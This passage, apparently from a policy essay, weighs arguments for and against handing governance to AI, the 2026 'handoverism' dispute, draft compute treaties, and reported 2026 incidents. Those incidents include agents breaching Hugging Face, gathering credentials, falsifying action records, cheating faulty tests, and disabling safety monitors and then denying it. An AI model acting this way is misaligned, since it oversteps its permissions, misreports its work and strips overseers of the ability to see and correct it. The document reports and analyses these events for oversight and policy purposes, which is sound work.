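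Another difficulty is that ordinary people may seem to have very little control to lose, since a single voter in a country of 50 million almost never decides an election. Pettit answers that citizens of a good democracy share control equally, with no voter ruling the others and nobody outside the electorate ruling them all. The people in the test case would also be equal, but none of them would have any control.

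Domination might still be worth accepting. Bales thinks that power over people can dominate them even when they happen to benefit from it, but he treats domination as one harm to weigh against the benefits. He also points out that a cruel dictator's loss of control is very different from a democracy's. Someone living under such a dictator might gain a great deal from a kind AI ruler and lose no political power, though they would lose the hope of ever having any.

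Bales also mentions that AI systems might set up institutions to limit their own power over people. This would help if people could enforce the limits, but if only the AIs could enforce them, the AIs could also repeal them.

### Knowing best and having the right to decide

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost (2026) examines whether political theory could justify rule by a superintelligence with a limited mandate. Rost finds that most theories of legitimate government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. For example, the political philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. People might be unable to tell whether a far more capable ruler was doing so.

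Rost also cites David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer that an expert should be the boss. A dietitian may know what a family should eat, but that doesn't give the dietitian a right to control their meals. The usual argument for AI rule is that AI would make better decisions. Even if that is true, it shows that people should listen to AI, and making them obey it would need a further argument.

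Joseph Raz's theory is more favorable to AI. Raz thinks an authority is legitimate if following its instructions helps people do what they already have good reason to do. People must be able to judge the authority's record, though they don't have to understand its reasoning. An AI that treats cancer might meet this test, since anyone can check how many patients survive. An AI that runs a whole society would be much harder to judge, because people would need to know how well they would have done without it, and the AI might be their main source of information. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that before long "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

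Rost sets six requirements for an AI authority: legitimacy, accountability, people's ability to correct it or shut it down, non-domination, limited scope, and resilience under stress. A superintelligence has serious structural problems with four of them. Better institutions might solve the problems of scope and resilience, but Rost thinks the other two problems, permanent domination and decisions made for reasons citizens can't follow, would require new political theory. The safeguards would also tend to fail together, because each depends on people being able to oversee the AI. People can oversee a central bank even though few voters understand its decisions, because a legislature can see whether prices are rising and change the bank's mandate.

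Rost would reject a proposal that fails any one of the six requirements, but acknowledges that existing institutions don't fully meet them all. Citizens of a flawed democracy, however, have some chance of improving it.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Suppose human governments make a serious mistake every 20 years and take ten years to correct it, so people spend half their time living with one. An AI that takes over makes only one serious mistake, after 500 years, but nobody can correct it. For the first 500 years, AI rule is far better. By year 1,000, people would have spent 500 years living with mistakes under either system, and from then on human government does better.

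The numbers are invented, and a wise AI would presumably correct most of its own mistakes. Mistakes about what to aim for are the dangerous ones, because an AI with the wrong aims would see nothing to correct. If the governments of Europe in 1700 had built a machine to rule by their values forever, it might still be protecting the slave trade. People could instruct an AI to improve its values over time, but they would then depend on it to change them in the right direction.

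This is probably the best practical reason to keep control, but it doesn't show that disempowerment is bad in itself, because it wouldn't apply to an AI that never went wrong. Still, neither the people in the test case nor the developers deciding whether to build the AI could know that it would never go wrong.

### Rule by AI, merger and succession

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes handoverism, the view that humanity should survive but entrust its future to AI. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who says that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for humanity. He would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

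Human self-government has a terrible record of wars, famines and preventable disease, and a share of control is no use to the people who die from them. People also find it easier to value self-government when they already have enough to eat. If an AI ruler would save millions of lives, those who reject it on principle have to justify that choice to the people who would die as a result.

But most of those benefits don't require giving AI political power. An AI system can discover a drug while a human regulator decides whether to approve it. Even if people wanted AI to govern, they could appoint it for ten years at a time and renew the appointment if it governed well. A defender of permanent AI rule therefore has to argue that people would wrongly take power back, or that a ruler who could be dismissed would do much worse. This is the hardest part of Alexander's proposal to defend, because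 an AI good enough to deserve permanent power would probably win every renewal.

**Merging with AI** would avoid the choice between human and AI rule. In a 2017 blog post, Sam Altman called it the best hope for avoiding conflict, and Elon Musk has supported technology that links brains to computers partly so that people can keep an advantage. If the merged beings were still recognisably the people who had merged, humanity would not have lost control. However, the machine part would presumably improve much faster than the brain and might eventually do nearly all the thinking. People who couldn't afford to merge, or didn't want to, would also live under the rule of those who had.

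Supporters of **succession** go further and think AI could be a worthy heir to humanity. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), argued in a 2023 talk that succession is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting. According to Teslo, the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis sees humans as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Musk has used the same word. Teslo says this view is uncommon even in San Francisco.

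Supporters of succession are right that a good future need not be a human one. Parents expect their children to outlive them and make their own decisions. Chin and colleagues also cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that self-control is usually good but control over others often isn't, as slavery shows. If some AI systems turned out to have interests of their own, permanent human control over them could be a serious wrong. But nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI system has experiences, so a successor that seemed worthy might have no inner life. Even a worthy successor wouldn't be enough to justify developers in speeding up the transfer of power without asking the people who are still alive.

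### The dispute of November 2026

Teslo's essay, published on 11 November, opens with a conversation with an employee of a big AI lab. The employee expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he was more afraid that everyone might die. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have consented to it.

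Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described the same attitude in a lecture at Harvard in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the industry agree on this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball "despises" the consensus and thinks it has already failed as a forecast, since its supporters would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment. But Ball concedes that much of liberalism may have to go if companies run by AI start to beat those run by humans. OpenAI published the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were Ball's own.

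A week later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that the idea had support at Anthropic, a rival company. People familiar with discussions there said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that Dario Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

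Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports Amodei's view that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which would be wrong even if it were more efficient. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same phrase Altman had used that month. He had mixed views on letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei would accept limits on using AI too autonomously to build the next AI. Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.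 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Several of these fit his distinction well enough, such as his statements that people would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI and that AI might one day lead laboratories and give human researchers orders. A passage in a 2024 essay is harder to reconcile with it. He described one possible future in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions, which is close to saying that self-government is valuable in itself.

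Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found that it matched his public record. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it fair to infer from Amodei's writing, and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic, that he supported a handover. Williams also cited a rough estimate by Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover.

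Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance may be hard to maintain. An AI that does every task of a finance ministry is running the ministry, even if a minister signs the budget. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted to replace people with machines. Mowshowitz complains that the leaders of every leading company know a handover would be unpopular but have no better plan. He thinks the only alternative at least as good is not to build superintelligence.

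### What the answer changes for the law

If disempowerment is bad only when it harms people, regulation needs only to ensure that AI is aligned. A licensing authority would have to check whether a system would reliably treat people well, and it could approve a benevolent ruler like Hinton's AI mother. If disempowerment is bad in itself, the authority would have to refuse even that system, or at least make sure that people could dismiss it. The law might also reserve some roles for people, however well AI performed in them.

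Training an AI to accept shutdown would not fully meet the second standard. If a system could resist and obeys only because it is inclined to, people still depend on its inclinations, as Nora depends on her husband's. Rost therefore wants a technical guarantee that people can shut the system down, even if they are less capable than it is. Nobody knows how to provide such a guarantee for a superintelligence, so anyone who insists on one has a reason to support a ban even if alignment succeeds.

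OpenAI now endorses limits of this kind in principle. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would rather never build it than give up humanity's control over its own future. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that the first would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. This is an odd measure, since a model's skill at predicting text is a poor guide to whether people could still overrule it. The proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept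 to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

Someone who can't decide whether self-government matters in itself still has a reason to prefer arrangements that people can end. A society that waits can still hand over control later, but it can't reverse a permanent handover. Waiting might lead to some deaths that a wise AI ruler would have prevented, though people could avoid many of them by using what AI discovers without putting it in charge.

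## Evidence that AI systems escape control or that people give it up

Waiting to regulate AI is an option only while people still have control. A good deal of new evidence on whether they are already losing it appeared in 2026. Some of it concerns AI systems that did things nobody had asked them to do, and the rest concerns people who let AI do their work or decide things for them. Much of it comes from AI companies, which choose what to publish about their own products, and none of it directly measures humanity's influence over its future.

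### The breach of Hugging Face

The best-documented case began in May 2026, while OpenAI was training several research models it did not mean to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on these models found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, though the company had meant to prevent both. One team noticed some of this in late May. The people who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not know how much it mattered. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the agents' message board, and restarted a series of hacking tests. By 8 July, agents had set up a new board.

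Over the next few days, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Other agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until the 19th, and staff connected the alarm to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

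Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated the attack as outsiders. Two of them work for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts. Because the transcripts were so long, they left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the report. The company paid the investigators no fee but gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

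The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI thinks the agents were mainly looking for answers, while Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Either way, the effort was pointless because the agents already had what they needed to pass. They kept trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's grader did not make.

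Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task. One held back until another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and then it continued. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents did this to fool the scorer, but false records would also mislead a safety team.

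This was a loss of control in the sense that OpenAI could not direct or correct systems it did not know were misbehaving, but it was not a loss of control over society. People stopped the agents, and the attack had grown out of attempts to pass a test. But OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and begun to gather access and credentials that might be useful to the group. OpenAI also took about eight weeks, from late May to late July, to work out what the first signs meant, and people might not have that long with a more capable system.

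OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it applies to its products. When it later repeated them with the standard instructions and software, the tendency to compromise computer systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, since the company had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

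### Cases that outsiders found first

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). At least one became public only because outsiders had found it. Researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that agents had made to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, from mid-May onwards. OpenAI confirmed the episode after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026). The company said it had not disclosed the case earlier because it resembled others it had already shared, and that it was time to set standards for disclosing such incidents (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Two days after Nolan's article, Fortune (2026) described traces on more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents had left links to help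 each other with tasks.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government learned of this only in September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay matters more than the damage, because a government cannot respond to an incident it doesn't know about. Duties to report incidents, like those in California and New York, are meant to prevent such delays, though California's would probably not have covered this case.

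The growing list of published cases doesn't establish a trend. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president told a subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done. A list of published cases doesn't provide them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, of which 21 come from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Anthropic's agents probably don't misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR could include only cases that a company had described in enough detail, so a company that publishes more looks worse. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many tasks the agents had done and how closely anyone was watching them.

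### Two pauses and two missing monitors

OpenAI responded to the July breach by pausing some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The company also extended its monitoring, which now uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

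In September, a month after OpenAI announced better isolation from the internet, one of its research models gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains such models with no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Opponents of regulation can cite the episode as evidence that control works, because OpenAI was able to stop its own models and willing to do so despite the disruption. Supporters can point out that the newly announced measures did not prevent the incident.

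Two more cases followed within a week of the restart. On 3 October an agent that was repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while searching the office chat, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts. Three days later, staff discovered that an agent had removed the monitoring from a program it was moving and then denied this to its user. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but it had no "satisfying explanation" (ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026)). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring off. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes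 that OpenAI did not class the two incidents among its most severe.

These two cases did far less harm than the July breach, but they are harder to dismiss. Impossible tasks account for much of what happened in July, whereas these agents were doing routine coding work. Both considered keeping the safeguards and decided against it. People can't correct a system unless they can see what it is doing, so an agent that casually removes a monitor weakens human control even if it isn't trying to avoid detection.

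### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has also disclosed cases of models escaping a test environment. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating by arguing that the company's models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm if such misalignment existed. Anthropic concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken its evidence against undetected misalignment.

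Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was indeed low, mainly because those models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

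This evidence comes closer than any single incident to showing whether humans are losing control to AI, and as of mid-2026 they probably are not. It is a poor guide to later years, because limited ability is the one safeguard that companies are working to remove. Hinton compares AI to a tiger cub, which is harmless only while its abilities are limited.

METR had much better access to Anthropic's private data for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Sceptics have reason to watch this threshold too, because Narayanan's confidence that people will stay in charge depends on AI research continuing to need them.

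### Cheating that spreads between agents

The agent that waited for a "GO" in July raises the question of how easily one AI system can lead another to misbehave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code failed. Only code written to trick the test could pass, and the instructions forbade such code. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

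| What the agent had in view | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| A shared team record, still empty | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, in nearly every case rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The surprising figure for the empty record came from one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the teams' instructions, only 4 of 68 did. The last row is more troubling for anyone who wants AI systems to police each other, because the reviewer caught all but one of 172 cheats and a third of the agents who saw them still cheated.

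Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. In small teams, one warning cut the number of cheats from 61 of 80 agents to 12, and a second cut it to two. But once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

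All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the study can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, but it largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests that training may prevent the problem, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

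The study is relevant to the common hope that if one AI system goes wrong, others will hold it in check. Although an agent that cheats on a test is not trying to gain power over people, a thousand agents may offer little more protection than one if they copy each other's faults. The study also suggests that licensing inspectors should test models in groups as well as alone, since they could otherwise miss how a model behaves around others.

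### What people hand over to chatbots

People can give up control without any system misbehaving. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. The signs were conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

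An AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Asking whether to send a message now would be mild, while handing over many decisions across different parts of life would be severe. In a check against human raters, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

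Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software, the most common use. Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted on Claude's advice in ways that did not seem their own. Some sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because few people return to tell a chatbot that its advice went badly.

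To look for a trend, the study used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of moderate or severe cases rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in what people talked about can't fully explain the increase. Other possible explanations are that different people started giving ratings or that users became more willing to confide in Claude.

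Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false, but well below average when they had acted on advice and regretted it. A company that trains its model on such ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse. The researchers tested a scoring model of the kind used in training and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers.

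The study does not measure human disempowerment in the sense that advocates of regulation mean. A man whose chatbot wrongly convinces him that his neighbours are spying on him has lost something important, but humanity's influence over its future is unchanged. Gradual disempowerment could also happen without any such conversations, because a firm can replace its accountants with AI without deceiving anybody. The study does support one part of the theory of gradual disempowerment, that some people willingly defer to AI and like the experience.

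Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows mathematically how such reliance could build up. Let ε be the share of a person's decisions that follow an AI's advice. Each round of advice wins over a fraction η of the decisions the person still makes alone, and a fraction δ of the existing reliance fades:

ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

In Oberman's model, people can gradually come to rely on an AI's advice. If 10% of a person's independent decisions become reliant in each round and 5% of their reliant decisions become independent again, someone who starts out fully independent follows the advice in more than half of their decisions after ten rounds, and levels off at two thirds. An AI rewarded for approval in each round does best by building up this reliance, provided the relationship lasts long enough. In one example, this becomes the best strategy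 when the relationship lasts 16 rounds rather than 15, so a safety check that looked only at short sessions would miss it. The model is theoretical, with no data behind it, and it leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan of their own.

### Jobs and decisions passed to AI

Data on jobs show little displacement so far. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 American layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off well over a million. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) also describes stalled hiring. Layoff counts are a crude measure, since companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the counts omit jobs that companies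 never advertised because AI could do them.

Even accurate employment figures would be weak evidence of whether people are losing power to AI. A country could lose many jobs to AI and vote to share the proceeds, or keep nearly everyone employed while managers approved whatever an AI system recommended. Labour's share of national income would be a better indicator of gradual disempowerment.

AI companies have handed over more of their work to AI than most employers have. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For monitoring training runs, the figure was 79%. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so these percentages don't show how much of the company's total research the agents do.

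People are also handing over the supervision of AI. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without human involvement. Wijk and colleagues could not have read their transcripts in time without AI. These choices are reasonable, since agents can produce tens of thousands of messages in a few days and no team of people could keep up. People can still reverse them for now, but they fit the pattern Kulveit and colleagues would predict, in which a series of sensible decisions leaves people less and less able to check the result.

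### Warnings or ordinary faults

Some experts treat the events of 2026 as a warning of much worse to come. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the July breach was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". OpenAI has also called the breach a "warning shot". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post on the book's first anniversary, draws attention to how the agents acquired resources, chose leaders and made sacrifices for the group. The newsletter thezvi argues that when a model breaks its restrictions to complete a task, and its user obviously wouldn't want that, this is the most classic alignment failure.

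The other reading is that companies made mistakes and are correcting them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the two companies put much of the blame on minor operational errors and on tasks that were too hard or impossible. Later results give this reading some support. OpenAI says its newer model, Astra, was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Transformer reports that Astra also scored 0.0%, the best possible result, on a test of whether it would cheat under conditions like those of July.

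The July breach bears on the older dispute over whether an AI system would seek power merely because power is useful. About 700 agents joined an attack on another company's computers for a test score, which is uncomfortably close to the behaviour of Russell's coffee-fetching robot. But some agents refused, and ordinary safeguards made such behaviour far rarer. The breach also fell far short of the permanent subjugation of humanity that Thorstad was discussing.

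Better test scores may not show that a model is safer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI might try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models to do well on the tests. OpenAI has also admitted that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models (The Stack, *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*). Fewer flags could therefore mean that Astra misbehaves less or that monitors catch less of its misbehavior.

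An outside body could help distinguish between these possibilities by counting serious misbehaviour per thousand real tasks and planting known examples to measure how many the monitors catch. If the rate kept falling as models grew more capable, the misbehaviour would look like ordinary faults. If the rate stayed level or rose after companies had removed the impossible tasks and extended their safeguards, the warnings would look right. The September and October cases give the warnings some support, but they are too few to show a trend.

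The agents' goals would also matter. Most of the behavior described in the published accounts served a task or helped other agents with theirs, though in July some agents gathered access and credentials they did not need for their own tasks. There would be much stronger evidence for the kind of AI takeover that prohibitionists fear if an agent kept its access to a system after its task ended, or resisted a shutdown when doing so could not improve its score.

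The best test for gradual disempowerment would be whether people can take work back from AI. Klarna could still rehire staff when its AI customer service disappointed. A ministry could test itself by working without AI for a month. If it managed, even slowly and at some expense, it would only have delegated the work. If its officials wanted to take the work back but no longer knew how to do it, they would have lost control of it, even if every AI system had worked perfectly.

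## Whether the rules could be enforced and agreed between countries

Most schemes for enforcing limits on advanced AI regulate computing power, because inspectors can count chips but cannot measure whether an AI system would take power from people. Chips are also a practical target because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised ones, which are expensive, use a great deal of electricity and come from a handful of factories. The most detailed scheme is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that MIRI's technical governance team published in November 2025. The team admits that no government is ready to sign it and that many of its numbers are best guesses.

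### Setting, declaring and checking a limit

The draft counts the mathematical operations that go into training a model, and its rules get stricter as the number rises.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Developers report the code and data beforehand, use only approved methods, and need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
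| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 on a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

MIRI's team would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The team instead chose to limit training to 10^24 operations, slightly below what the leading models of the time had used. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had taken about 3 × 10^24 operations, and 50 to 100 existing models had already exceeded the limit. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill starts at ten times this limit, and Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher. Countries have agreed before to limits below their current level. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

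Each country would then have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) and move it into a declared facility. The country would give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would have to declare anything. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. An undeclared cluster of this size could therefore train a small model, but would take a very long time to exceed the main limit.

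New chips would be easier to track than old ones because so few companies are involved in making them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Old chips are already scattered. MIRI's team thinks intelligence agencies could find a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, is unsure about one with 1,000, and expects clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

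Companies could keep using declared chips to run existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish that from training new ones. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does, so inspectors could insist on cables too slow for training. They could also install cameras, measure the building's power use, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Chips that reliably report their own use might make most visits unnecessary, but the draft suggests these are two to five years away.

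At the speed assumed above, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in under three hours, so the draft requires continuous monitoring rather than occasional visits. But a country that expelled the inspectors could have a forbidden model long before anyone had agreed on sanctions. MIRI's team considered preventing this by destroying the world's AI chips, but decided that the loss of useful AI would probably be too great.

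The United States and China would run the treaty through a council on which each has a veto. Countries that broke the rules or refused to join would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then other measures to disrupt their projects. Because of these vetoes, the scheme would last only as long as both governments wanted it to.

### Why a fixed limit gets looser

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. The draft cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability have fallen by a factor of three each year. If a dangerous level of ability takes 10^25 operations when the treaty comes into force, ten times the limit, then at that rate developers could reach it within the limit about two years later.

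| Years later | Operations needed | Time on 16 undeclared H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 20 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.7 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 9 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 3 months |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 10 days |

Shortly after the second year, a developer could train the dangerous model without exceeding the limit, though inspectors could still refuse permission. By the sixth year, someone with $500,000 worth of old chips could train it in ten days without telling anybody. Progress is also uneven. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which is roughly two years' progress in one step.

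The technical body could lower the limit each year, but it would soon have to monitor ordinary computers. MIRI's team considers that morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so the draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. The draft would still allow research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and protect whistleblowers. The team estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical, so this oversight may be feasible. The team concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

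A newer problem is that AI can do some of the forbidden research. When MIRI's team wrote the draft, it saw little sign that running existing models could substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. OpenAI's agents now do much of the company's shorter research tasks. A data centre running such agents might develop a better training method even though inspectors had correctly found that no models were being trained there. To prevent this, inspectors would have to monitor what the models were working on, which is far more intrusive than checking cables and electricity meters.

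### Open weights, theft and secret projects
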